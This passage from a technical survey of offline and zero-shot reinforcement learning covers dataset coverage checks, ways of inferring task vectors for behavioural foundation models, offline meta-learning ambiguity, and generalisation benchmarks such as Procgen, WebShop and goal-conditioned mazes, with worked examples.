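| Maze, exploratory data (return) | 427 | 308 | 514 | 671 |
| Narrow data, original task (normalised score) | 49 | 64 | 46 | 74 |

RLDP does better than FB throughout, but PSM scores slightly higher than RLDP with the three robots. On narrow data, RLDP leads most clearly, scoring best on five of the six datasets, and HILP rises from last to second. Rankings on exploratory data therefore predict performance on narrow data poorly.

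For narrow data, Jajoo and colleagues gave every method an extra term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. Since the reward hadn't changed, those actions were already suitable, so the scores are partly due to this term. On one walker dataset, features trained only to be varied, without any prediction, scored 95, compared with 101 for RLDP. Adding FB's loss to RLDP's reduced the score on that dataset from 101 to 27 and the score on a hopping robot from 76 to 49, but made no real difference for the cheetah. These results support the view that learning features through policies is risky when data are narrow, though each setting had only four training runs.

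RLDP's guarantee also depends on coverage. The bound on its loss includes a factor for how much the best policy's visits differ from the learned policy's, relative to the data. This factor is finite only if the data contain what both policies do. In the right-only corridor, the best policy for the left-hand goal goes left, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### What to check in a dataset before training

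If the dataset was recorded from a controller built for one task, the new task should at least share most of its movements with the old one, as walking does with standing. The dataset must also include whatever the new reward depends on. For example, researchers can't relabel a delivery robot's log with a noise penalty if the robot didn't record noise.

A map of visited states should be supplemented with a count of the different actions that occur in similar states. The right-only data, for example, cover cells 3 and 4 but contain only one action in each. It also helps to check whether the recordings together connect the places that matter, even if no single trip does.

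When the eventual reward is unknown, one can test a dataset by relabelling it with several plausible rewards, including one that opposes the recorded behaviour. If almost every transition gets the same reward, or the best recorded stretches still score badly, the data probably lack something important. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen note that no clear measure of dataset quality exists for unknown tasks, and used the score of offline TD3 as a stand-in.

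A few training runs on relabelled data can therefore serve as a test of the dataset. If plain TD3 succeeds, coverage is probably good and a general method has a fair chance. If only TD3+BC succeeds, the data are narrow and conservative training or recorded-action methods are safer. If both fail, more data will probably help more than a different algorithm, and the mixing experiments suggest that even a modest share of exploratory recordings can be enough. Old recordings are also worth keeping, since Yarats and colleagues found that discarding the early part of an exploration run, when the agent was still clumsy, made the resulting policies worse.

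## Working out the new reward at deployment

A family of pre-trained policies, often called a behavioural foundation model, can't act on a new reward until that reward is converted into a task vector. Most zero-shot methods assume that a large sample of recorded states can be scored for the new reward, which a program does in a simulator. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that scoring is harder for a robot that works from camera images, because judging success from one image can be difficult or expensive. The training data may also be proprietary or no longer available.

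### From labels to a task vector

Given $n$ states $s_i$ with rewards $r_i$, the usual method is linear regression on the features:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - \phi(s_i)\cdot z\big)^2$$

The reward-weighted average in forward-backward (FB) methods gives the same answer when the components of $B$ are uncorrelated and equally scaled over the labelled states.

If 50 features can express the reward exactly and the labels contain no errors, labels for 50 sufficiently different states are enough to recover it. Otherwise, the part of the reward that the features miss acts like noise. With $d$ features and $n$ labels, sampling adds an average squared error of roughly $d/n$ times the variance of that noise, or about 0.5% of the variance for 50 features and 10,000 labels. Rare rewards require more labels than this suggests. If one state in 1,000 earns a reward, 10,000 labels include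 only about ten rewarded states. For the same reason, 32 examples can be too few for functional reward encoding.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 reward labels for most tasks and 50,000 for a simulated humanoid. A person taking five seconds per label would need about 69 hours to provide 50,000.

### Correct labels and the wrong policy

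Regression minimises the average error, so common states count most. Suppose a robot can park in one of five bays in a row, numbered −2 to 2, and the only feature is the bay number. A positive $z$ sends the robot to bay 2, and a negative $z$ sends it to bay −2. Bay 2 earns 1 per step, bay −1 earns 0.6 and the others earn nothing. If every bay appears equally often in the data, then

$$\hat z = \frac{2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.6}{4+1+0+1+4} = 0.14$$

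and the robot parks in bay 2, which is correct. If bay −1 appears ten times as often as each of the others, then

$$\hat z = \frac{2 \times 1 - 10 \times 0.6}{4+10+0+1+4} = -0.21$$

and the robot parks in bay −2, where it earns nothing. All the labels are correct and the family contains the right policy, but the regression selects the wrong one. More labels from the same source would not help.

This happens because the feature cannot express the reward. When the features fit the reward exactly, any sufficiently varied sample gives the same $\hat z$. FB's average, however, can change even for a reward that $B$ expresses perfectly, if the labelled states come from a different distribution than the training data. Regression on $B$ corrects for this.

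In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) showed the bias on a ring-shaped area where most of the data came from near the inner edge. They gave FB three rewards, shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. The rewards reconstructed from FB's task vectors were blurred and mainly fitted the densely sampled region. A different choice of task vector recovered the shapes without retraining the model.

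A poorly fitted reward does not always lead to a poor policy. Let $\Delta r$ be the error in the fitted reward, and $\Delta M$ the difference in expected visits between the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward and the one that is optimal for the true reward. Tu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \lVert \Delta M\rVert_1\,\lVert \Delta r\rVert_\infty$$

Since any policy's expected visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the first factor is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting that value gives the earlier bound for keeping an old policy. But if both policies have the same expected visits, the regret is zero however badly the rewards fit.

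Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a stand-in. Their method, BLS, puts the labelled states with the highest rewards in a set $G$ and the rest in a set $N$. Starting from the regression's answer, it adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)\cdot z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\big(\phi(s)\cdot z - \phi(s)\cdot\hat z\big)^2\right]$$

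The two logarithms widen the gap between the fitted rewards of good and ordinary states, and the last term limits how far the result departs from the regression. In the parking example, with bay 2 in $G$, the logarithms always push $z$ upwards, towards the correct bay. The optimisation took about a second.

In one maze, regression succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features but 9% with 500, using the same number of labels. BLS succeeded 88% of the time with 50 features and 80% with 500. So more features can make regression much worse, even though they can in principle express more rewards.

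The gain on the humanoid is harder to interpret. Across five trained models, BLS raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.65, where 1 is an expert's score. But a simpler rule that gives high-reward states exponentially more weight scored 0.61, so most of the gain comes from weighting states unequally. When the goal is a known pose, supplying it directly works better than regression. Setting $z = B(g)$ succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 14% for regression.

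### Collecting rewards by acting

Sometimes nobody can label states with rewards in advance. For example, the reward may be a user's reaction, which the agent receives only after acting. Experience collected without rewards would not reveal this, so the agent has to visit states and observe their rewards. It can explore with the family of purposeful policies it already has, rather than at random.

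OpTI-BFM, the method that Rupf and colleagues propose, chooses among these policies optimistically. It repeats four operations at each time step:

1. It estimates the task vector from the rewards so far, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large values: $\hat z = V^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_i)r_i$, where $V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top$.
2. It uses $V$ to measure the uncertainty of this estimate. Directions that the visited features have rarely covered remain uncertain.
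3. It scores candidate task vectors by the highest return that is still plausible, and picks the best:

$$z_t = \arg\max_z\ \psi(s_t,z)\cdot\hat z + \beta\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^\top V^{-1}\,\psi(s_t,z)}$$

4. It takes one action with the policy for $z_t$ and records the reward.

Here $\psi(s_t,z)$ is the successor features of the policy for $z$, and $\beta$ controls how much uncertainty counts in a policy's favour. In practice, the method compares 128 random candidates from the plausible region.

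In the five-cell corridor, let the features again be "entered left end" and "entered right end", with $\lambda = \beta = 1$. The agent has reached the right end eight times, earning 0.5 each time, and has never tried the left. The estimate is $\hat z = (0, 4/9)$, and $V$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal. From cell 3, going right scores $0.9 \times 4/9 + 0.9/\sqrt 9 = 0.70$, and going left scores $0 + 0.9/\sqrt 1 = 0.90$. The agent therefore tries the left end, although its best estimate of the reward there is zero. If it earns nothing there, the score for left drops to $0.9/\sqrt 2 = 0.64$ and the agent goes back to the right. The bonus for the right end shrinks with each visit, and after ten more visits the agent tries the left end again.

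An agent that simply followed $\hat z$ would never go left, even if the left end paid 10.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total regret over $n$ episodes grows no faster than $d\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks as $d/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proof assumes exact successor features, policies that are each optimal for their own task vector, a reward that is linear in the features apart from random noise, an exact search for the best candidate, and bounded features and weights. It covers only the version that changes its task vector between episodes, not the version that changes it at every step, which learned faster in the experiments.

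They tested the method with FB on a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it performed as well as the policy that regression selects from 50,000 labels. The data it collected was also more efficient for identifying the task than data from a general exploration algorithm. The method can start from a few existing labels if they are available, and it can follow a reward that changes over time if it gradually gives old observations less weight. When the walker's target speed changed during a long episode, the version that didn't reduce these weights adapted poorly, but reducing them too quickly left the agent too uncertain to settle on good behaviour.

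Matching the regression is a modest target because Tu and colleagues improved on it so much. OpTI-BFM is also limited by the features. In the corridor, neither feature registers a step into cell 3, so the agent could collect a reward there a hundred times without changing its estimate.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon derive almost the same rule in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* and show how an agent using it explores a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. When each feature marks membership of one group of cells, $V$ counts visits to each group, and the bonus favours groups with few visits. The agent steps into a group and moves on without visiting its far corners. Exploring only what the features can distinguish saves time if the reward depends on those features, but otherwise the agent misses the reward.

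Their agent could act optimally after about 100 to 150 noisy rewards. Labelling the whole grid would have taken 81, so learning the reward by acting did not save labels here, but it is the only option when the reward is unknown in advance. The test rewards were exact combinations of the features, and the exploration bonus was adjusted by hand. Their regret bound is incomplete because it limits regret by a sum of uncertainty terms without showing how slowly that sum grows.

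### Searching for a better policy in the family

Even when the reward is known, the inferred task vector $z$ may not be the best one available. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) tested this by leaving the trained policies unchanged and searching only over $z$, using real rewards from the environment. The search started from the $z$ given by regression and used two methods.

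LoLA draws several task vectors near the current one, $z$, and runs each one's policy from the same state for 100 or 250 steps. It adds the predicted value of the final state to the reward collected in each run, then moves $z$ towards the vectors that did better. This requires resetting the environment to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot. ReLA doesn't need resets, and instead trains a small network to predict the value of the part of the reward that the features don't capture, then adjusts $z$ to increase the corrected value.

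Across 64 simulated tasks, these searches improved performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes, so the families contained better policies than regression had found. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA sometimes got worse at first. Retraining the whole policy network caused larger drops, and with the humanoid it destroyed the existing skills within a few steps. In another test, searches that used the true reward consistently beat those that used the fitted one, so the poor fit accounts for much of the loss in performance.

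Asadulaev and colleagues search over $z$ without new interaction. Their method, ZOL, uses FB to estimate how much more often a policy would visit a state than the dataset does:

$$w_z(s) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]\cdot B(s)$$

Weighting the recorded rewards by $w_z$ gives an estimate of the policy's return, and the method adjusts $z$ to increase it. In the second parking dataset, bay 2 makes up one record in 14. A policy that stays there visits it 14 times as often as it appears in the data, so its estimated reward per step is $14 \times \frac{1}{14} \times 1 = 1$. The same calculation gives 0 for bay −2, and the overrepresented bay −1 no longer matters. However, the estimate depends on $F$ and $B$ being accurate, and it leaves out any rewards in places that the dataset doesn't contain.

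On 16 control tasks, ZOL raised FB's average return from 593 to 627. Tu and colleagues compared all these ways of choosing $z$ for the same FB models on OGBench, a benchmark of mazes and object-moving tasks with sparse rewards:

| Method | What it needs for a new reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Labelled states | 40.8 |
| ZOL | Labelled states and a short optimisation | 40.2 |
| BLS | Labelled states and a short optimisation | 44.8 |
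| ReLA | A starting vector and 20 episodes with rewards | 38.8 |
| LoLA | A starting vector and 20 episodes with rewards | 41.6 |

Twenty episodes of practice made little difference on average, probably because sparse rewards provide little information to guide a search. ZOL's effect varied widely around its average, raising success from 8% to 34% on a task with several objects but lowering it from 52% to 42% in a large maze.

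### When this stops being zero-shot

None of these methods changes the pre-trained policies. Regression followed by a single use of $z$ meets the strict standard of Di Ventura and colleagues, instant extraction, because the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of stored behaviours. A search over $z$ differs from fine-tuning because it only selects among policies the model already has. However, Di Ventura and colleagues see no clear point at which a search becomes too long to count as zero-shot, and they suggest describing how far a method is from instant extraction. ReLA is further from it than BLS or ZOL because it trains a new network on data from the test task.

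The instant extraction criterion considers how much computation a method needs, but not how many reward labels. A method that receives 50,000 labels and performs one regression meets it, while OpTI-BFM, which needs about a tenth as many, is borderline because it has to search and collect them itself. For a hospital or a robot's owner, the labels may cost far more than the computation. A fair comparison would report the computation, the number of labels, and any reward lost while the agent was still finding out what to do.

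Changing $z$ during an episode can produce new behaviour, even though each action comes from a stored policy. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon note that an agent could alternate between two task vectors to stay in a state where no single vector would keep it.

### When the behaviour gives the task away

In another approach, offline meta-reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recordings how to identify a new task. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) uses the complete training logs of many ordinary agents, each trained on its own task. In the paper's main illustration, the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, and each logged agent eventually learned to go straight to its own goal. The new agent doesn't know where its goal is, so it has to sweep along the semicircle in its first episode and can go straight to the goal in the next, a strategy none of the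 logged agents used.

One method trains a network to turn the history of states, actions and rewards into a belief about the current task. It adds this belief to every recorded state, then uses Q-learning to find a policy that acts well given the belief, which includes exploring when the belief is uncertain.

The belief network can learn to infer the goal from the cells an agent visits instead of from the reward. Suppose the corridor logs come from two agents, one that always went right and earned 1 in cell 5, and one that always went left and earned 1 in cell 1. The network can tell these logs apart perfectly after one step without using the reward, because the first agent is then in cell 4 and the second is in cell 2.

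At deployment, the agent chooses its own first step. If it steps right, the network outputs "goal right" wherever the goal actually is, and the agent continues to cell 5. If it earns nothing there, the network has no basis for revising its output, because the logs contain no unrewarded visit to cell 5. An agent that repeats this in the next episode averages 0.45 in both episodes, whereas one that inferred from the missing reward that the goal was elsewhere would average 0.45 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

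More logs of the same kind can't solve this. The same data could have come from a single corridor with rewards at both ends, where one agent goes right and another goes left. Dorfman and colleagues call such data ambiguous. They prove that the data are not ambiguous if, for every pair of tasks, both sets of logs include the same state and action for at least one case where the tasks differ in reward or dynamics. In the corridor, both sets of logs would need to include an agent entering the same end.

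When tasks differ only in their rewards, relabelling can supply the missing overlap. The algorithm takes a recorded trip from one task and replaces its rewards with those of another, randomly chosen task. The trip to cell 1 then appears twice, with a reward of 1 under "goal left" and a reward of 0 under "goal right". The movements are identical, so the network has to use the reward to tell the tasks apart. As in hindsight experience replay, the copied trip is valid because the tasks share the same dynamics. If the dynamics differ, the copy may be invalid, so Dorfman and colleagues propose changing how the data are collected instead.

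With these remedies, agents explored considerably better than methods that guess a task, act as if the guess were right and then guess again, even when those methods could train online. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that choosing the new task carefully worked better than choosing it at random. However, it tested this in online training, where the aim was to learn from fewer samples, not to address ambiguity.

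Relabelling requires the reward function of every training task, but many logs contain only the rewards the agent received. A network could learn each task's reward function from that task's log, but the "goal right" log has no data on cell 1, where the relabelled trip needs a reward. OpTI-BFM avoids this problem because it doesn't learn to recognise tasks from logs. Its regression uses only features and rewards, so an unrewarded visit to the right end lowers its estimate for that end, whichever policy made the visit.

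## Experiments with offline-trained policies on unseen levels, instructions and goals

A delivery robot trained on recordings may later encounter a building, instruction or destination that isn't in them. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for testing offline methods on situations missing from their training data. One part uses Procgen games, where the levels are new but the reward function stays the same. The other uses a simulated online shop, where each new instruction changes the reward.

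### New levels in Procgen

For each of the 16 games, an agent learned online for 25 million steps on 200 levels, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that learns from its own fresh experience. Mediratta and colleagues then recorded 1 million transitions of the agent's play on those levels and trained six offline methods on the recordings: behavioural cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer, and a transformer that clones actions from the history of the episode. They tuned the methods on 50 further levels and tested them on 100 others. Levels differ in layout, starting state and dynamics.

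The researchers ran the policy on the validation levels after every pass through the data and stopped training once ten passes had brought no improvement, so the tuning was not strictly offline.

Each game's returns were rescaled so that 0 and 1 stood for fixed low and high reference scores, then averaged over games. On this scale, PPO beat all six offline methods on both training and unseen levels, and behavioural cloning beat the other five. PPO had learned from 25 times as many transitions, which it had collected itself.

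Mediratta and colleagues give these averages only as charts, but they also give returns for each game, which show where cloning's lead comes from. In the table, each arrow points from the return on training levels to the return on unseen levels.

| Game | Recorded PPO agent | Cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.6 | 9.5 → 8.3 | 9.4 → 8.1 | 8.6 → 7.2 | 8.5 → 7.7 |
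| Maze | 9.2 | 9.0 → 4.5 | 8.7 → 3.9 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 7.5 → 2.7 |
| Miner | 12.5 | 12.4 → 7.9 | 11.4 → 1.5 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| Heist | 8.0 | 7.8 → 2.4 | 7.3 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 0.4 | 5.0 → 0.6 |
| StarPilot | 27.7 | 20.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 10.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |
| BossFight | 8.1 | 7.2 → 5.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 |

Cloning had the highest return on unseen levels in 12 of the 16 games. CQL or IQL led in the other four: StarPilot, BossFight, FruitBot and BigFish.

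Much of the weakness of CQL and IQL on new levels in Miner and Heist comes from having learned less from the data, since both were already far behind cloning on the training levels. The Decision Transformer, by contrast, nearly matched cloning on the training levels in Miner but lost almost all of its performance on new ones.

Cloning should do well when an expert provides the data, so Mediratta and colleagues also tried recordings of mixed quality. Half came from the finished PPO agent and the rest from an earlier version with half its score. In a single environment, methods that estimate values usually beat cloning on such data, because the estimates help identify the better actions. On unseen Procgen levels, cloning still had the best average score. It led in nine games, a value-based method led in the same four as before, and one of the two transformers led in the remaining three. The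 average gap between training and unseen levels was similar for all the methods, so cloning's advantage again came mostly from learning the training levels better.

A faulty implementation of the other methods could also have produced this result. To check, the researchers trained and tested on one level at a time. With mixed-quality data from a single level, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games, as earlier work had found. Cloning's advantage appeared only when the data came from many levels.

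Performance also depended on reasonably good recordings. When Mediratta and colleagues trained on up to 10 million transitions sampled from PPO's complete training log, which includes poor play from early in training, every method did badly even on the training levels.

They then varied the number of levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the dataset at 1 million transitions. Returns on unseen levels rose for every method, while returns on training levels hardly changed. Increasing the dataset from 1 to 10 million transitions on the same 200 levels helped only slightly, and the gap between training and unseen levels stayed about as large. For the delivery robot, this suggests spreading the recordings across many buildings rather than concentrating them in a few.

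However, the experiment changed the agent that made the recordings as well as the number of levels. The recordings from 100,000 levels came from a PPO agent trained on 100,000 levels. Such an agent may play more generally than one trained on 200, and a clone could copy that behaviour. Recording one fixed agent on different numbers of levels would show how much of the benefit comes from the variety of the data alone.

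### Scores no better than chance

Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level, so cloning's return of 2.4 means that it completed about a quarter of the unseen levels. Random actions earned more, 3.15, on unseen Heist levels in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), which evaluated them on the same levels and with the same code as a set of PPO agents trained online.

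Random play in Heist scored higher than any of the six offline methods did in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different levels and code, so a difference of a few tenths means little. But none of the six methods showed any skill on unseen Heist levels, so their scores there can't be used to judge which generalises best. In CoinRun, by contrast, random play scored 3.28 and all six offline methods scored at least 7.

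Keshari also found that scores depend on whether the agent samples actions from its policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable one. PPO agents trained for 8 million steps on Miner scored 5.93 on unseen levels when sampling and 0.60 when taking the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling. An agent without any randomness can repeat a failing move indefinitely, which may explain the Miner result, although Keshari did not isolate the cause.

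Cloning may lead in some games partly because a cloned policy can sample its actions, whereas value-based methods normally take the action with the highest value. When trained on the mixed-quality Miner data, the three value-based methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on unseen levels, below Keshari's figure for random play, while cloning scored 6.6. If the value-based agents were getting stuck, a little randomness at test time might close part of the gap.

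Researchers often don't examine their choice of action rule. Keshari audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on unseen levels. All eleven sample actions for their policy-gradient agents (agents trained by adjusting action probabilities directly, as in PPO), and nine do so without an explicit setting at that point in the code.

The trained agents in this study were weaker than standard ones because most were trained for only 8 million steps. In Heist, the return on unseen levels was still no better than random after 25 million steps under a somewhat different configuration. It was 3.00, although the return on training levels had risen to 6.94. Measuring the random return takes minutes, and it would be even more useful in tests with changed rewards, because a new reward function also changes the random return.

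### Practising in imagined levels

If variety matters more than quantity, a learned model might supply some of the missing variety. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imagined Autocurricula* on seven Procgen games, again using new levels and an unchanged reward. For each game, they trained a world model to predict the next image from 1 million transitions of expert, half-trained and random play, recorded on 200 levels. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model's predictions, starting from recorded states, while another network predicted the rewards.

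The method, IMAC, also chooses the states from which the agent starts practising. Half the time, the agent starts from a random recorded state. Otherwise, it returns to a state from which its results were recently better than it had estimated, a sign that it still has something to learn there. The table gives returns on unseen levels. The column for random practice shows results with the same world model but without this choice of starting states.

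| Game | Cloning | Best other offline method | World model, random practice | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 3.84 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 1.82 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 1.11 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

IMAC beat the best of the six offline methods by 17% to 47%. Training in the world model from random starting states did only about as well as behaviour cloning, so most of the gain came from choosing the starting states.

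The comparison probably favours IMAC somewhat. Güzel and colleagues chose the games partly because offline methods had done poorly on them, and the seven include none of the four in which CQL or IQL had beaten cloning. A third component of the dataset was random play, which cloning copies along with everything else. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, cloning from expert recordings alone scored higher than IMAC does here in four of the seven games, including 8.3 in CoinRun and 7.9 in Miner, so better recordings can raise scores as much as a better method can. IMAC's return in Heist is also slightly below Keshari's figure for random play.

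IMAC would need a new reward network and another round of practice to handle a new reward function. Practice took about four days on one GPU for each agent.

### Teams of agents on new tasks

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested variety with teams of agents. Their four simulated environments involve warehouse deliveries, gathering food, connecting points on a grid without blocking teammates, and small battles. Tasks within an environment differ in features such as the layout, the size of the grid and the number of agents, so the dynamics change, but the scoring rule stays the same. For example, a warehouse team earns 1 point per delivery in every task.

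The experiment used 28 training tasks and 34 unseen test tasks. The data came from regular intervals throughout online training, so they included both clumsy and skilled play. The researchers compared cloning, CQL and Oryx, a value-based method for teams, all with the same underlying network.

Training on the full set of tasks instead of one multiplied the score on unseen tasks by 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the battles, 2.9 on the grid and 1.3 in food gathering. In the warehouse, adding transitions from the same tasks improved training scores but not test scores. The Procgen results follow the same pattern, despite quite different environments and a different kind of data. Larger networks also helped in the warehouse, up to about 6 million parameters.

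The ranking of methods was different. In this table, 1 is the score that the online agents reached on the same tasks:

| Method | Warehouse | Food | Grid | Battles | All unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CQL | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Cloning | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

A value-based method scores highest in each of the four environments, but it is not always the same method. Cloning is within about 0.01 of the top score in two of them. Oryx's overall lead of 0.03 is about the size of the statistical error. The evidence against cloning is clearest in the warehouse environment.

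Data quality cannot fully explain why the results of Hidaoui and colleagues differ from those of Mediratta and colleagues. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier data being purely expert, but the earlier study also used mixed-quality data, and cloning still performed best. No method in that study worked on data sampled from a complete training log, which was the closest match to the team data. The two studies also differ in their networks, in how they balance data from different tasks and in how they train value estimates, and any of these could matter.

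Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why variety should help. Suppose the trained policy has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every training task. Let $d$ measure how much two tasks differ in rewards and dynamics, and let $L$ limit how fast any policy's return can change with that distance. The regret on a new task $z$ is then at most

$$\varepsilon + 2L\,\min_i d(z_i, z)$$

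where the minimum runs over the training tasks $z_i$. The argument is the same as for keeping an old policy after a small change in reward. More training tasks make it likelier that one of them is close to $z$, whereas more recordings of the same tasks can only reduce $\varepsilon$.

The bound is less encouraging when rewards conflict. In the five-cell corridor with a hidden goal, no single policy can bring $\varepsilon$ below 0.45, however many recordings it learns from. The team policies received no task label either, but could infer much of what they needed from their observations.

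### New instructions in WebShop

Mediratta and colleagues' benchmark includes WebShop, a simulated shopping website with more than a million real products. The agent might be told to buy a blue, easy-to-use electric foot grinder for less than 50 dollars. It looks through search results and product pages, selects options and buys something. The reward, at most 10, depends on how well the purchase fits the instruction, so the same purchase can earn 10 under one instruction and much less under another. The starting page also changes, but the website works the same way throughout.

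The data were 452 human demonstrations, split into 398 for training and 54 for validation. The demonstrators' average reward in the training set was 7.5. The test used 500 other instructions. Because the policy takes the instruction as input, cloning each demonstration can train it to match its actions to the instruction.

On WebShop, Mediratta and colleagues could run only behavioural cloning, BCQ and CQL. Many pages contain 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the two transformers could not fit several steps of history into their input. IQL was difficult to apply because the available actions differ from page to page.

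Mediratta and colleagues reported two measures: a score, which is the average reward multiplied by ten, and a success rate, which counts only purchases that earn the full reward. Cloning had the highest score on both training and test instructions. BCQ had a slightly higher success rate than cloning on training instructions, but a lower one on test instructions. In the published chart, no method scores much above 60 or succeeds much more than 25% of the time. The researchers think that BCQ bought only when it was confident, whereas cloning also bought products that partly matched the instructions and so earned partial rewards.

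Cloning scored not much lower on new instructions than on training ones. With longer training, however, all three methods did much better on the training instructions and worse on the new ones, so they were overfitting. The small gap may also be misleading, because the training score is an average over 500 instructions but the training data contain only 398 demonstrations. At least 102 of those instructions must therefore have been new to the policy too, which makes the gap look smaller than it was.

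To get more data, the researchers recorded up to 10,000 episodes from a policy that WebShop's creators had already trained by cloning human demonstrations. Performance improved sharply up to 500 episodes and changed little after that. Cloning again did best at every dataset size. The recorded policy scored 59.9 on the test instructions and succeeded 29.1% of the time, so the plateau may partly reflect that policy's limits. The number of instructions also grew with the number of episodes, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the Procgen experiments were meant to do.

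WebShop is the only part of the benchmark in which the reward function changes, and its results support few general conclusions. They cover three methods in one environment, with three training runs per method. They include no agent trained online for comparison, so the low success rates may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from offline training.

The test also doesn't measure how unfamiliar the new instructions were. Mediratta and colleagues did not hold out whole categories of products, so a policy trained on requests for cushion covers may have been tested on another cushion cover. The policies also had help with language from BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text, and from a separate pre-trained network that generated the search queries. The search results were therefore related to the request before the policy made its first choice. An agent that always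 bought the first result would probably earn some partial rewards, so WebShop scores should be compared with a simple baseline, as Procgen returns should.

### New goals, and familiar goals from new starting points

A goal describes a reward more simply than a shopping request does, and it is easier to control how far a new goal lies from the training goals. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, built a benchmark of 26 tasks for policies that receive a goal as input, where changing the goal changes the reward. The test goals come from the same distribution as the training goals in 9 of the tasks and from a different distribution in the other 17.

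Yang and colleagues found that weighted imitation, the kind of cloning that IQL uses, generalised to new goals better than methods that rely on pessimistic value estimates. This agrees with cloning's lead in Procgen and WebShop. Even so, Mediratta and colleagues summarise the study as showing that existing methods did not generalise to unseen goals. Yang and colleagues' method, GOAT, builds on weighted imitation and did considerably better than earlier methods on the benchmark.

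Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, studied a case in which every goal is familiar but the combination of start and goal is new. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of trips between the lobby and the east-wing flats, and of trips between the lobby and the west wing, but none from an east flat to a west flat. The building and its dynamics stay the same, but to make that trip the robot has to stitch together parts of the recorded ones.

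Goal-conditioned cloning has no built-in way to stitch trips together. For each recorded action, it uses a later state from the same trip as the goal. East flats are therefore never paired with west flats as goals, however many trips the robot records. Ghugare and colleagues prove this with a five-state example. One recorded policy goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. No trip contains both 2 and 4, but Q-learning can stitch the two routes together at state 3 to get from 2 to 4.

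To test this, they recorded new datasets in three maze layouts, with a rolling ball and with a four-legged robot. Each recorded policy stayed within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. Each test put the start and goal in different regions, and each experiment used five training runs. The Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler network that also clones actions for a given goal, struggled. Ten times as much data only slightly improved the Decision Transformer's results in the ball mazes, and more layers made no difference.

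Even the occasional success could be accidental. In an example with five states, the Decision Transformer solved the unseen combination in 3 of 10 training runs. In those runs, it had learned to ignore the goal and always take the same action in the starting state, which happened to be correct. When Ghugare and colleagues varied the recorded actions so that the network could no longer ignore the goal, it failed in all 10 runs.

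Their remedy is a form of data augmentation that joins trips during training. The algorithm first groups nearby states. It then takes a recorded action and its goal, finds another trip that passes through the goal's group, and replaces the goal with a later state from that trip. An action on the way from an east flat to the lobby then also serves as an example of how to start a journey to a west flat. This is safe for cloning, unlike an arbitrary change of goal, because the recorded action leads to a place from which the new goal can be reached.

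This improved both methods in five of the six mazes. Across ten tasks, some with images as input, it raised performance by up to a factor of 2.5. It depends on a reasonable measure of distance between states. For example, if the algorithm treats two points on opposite sides of a wall as close, it will join trips that no robot could combine.

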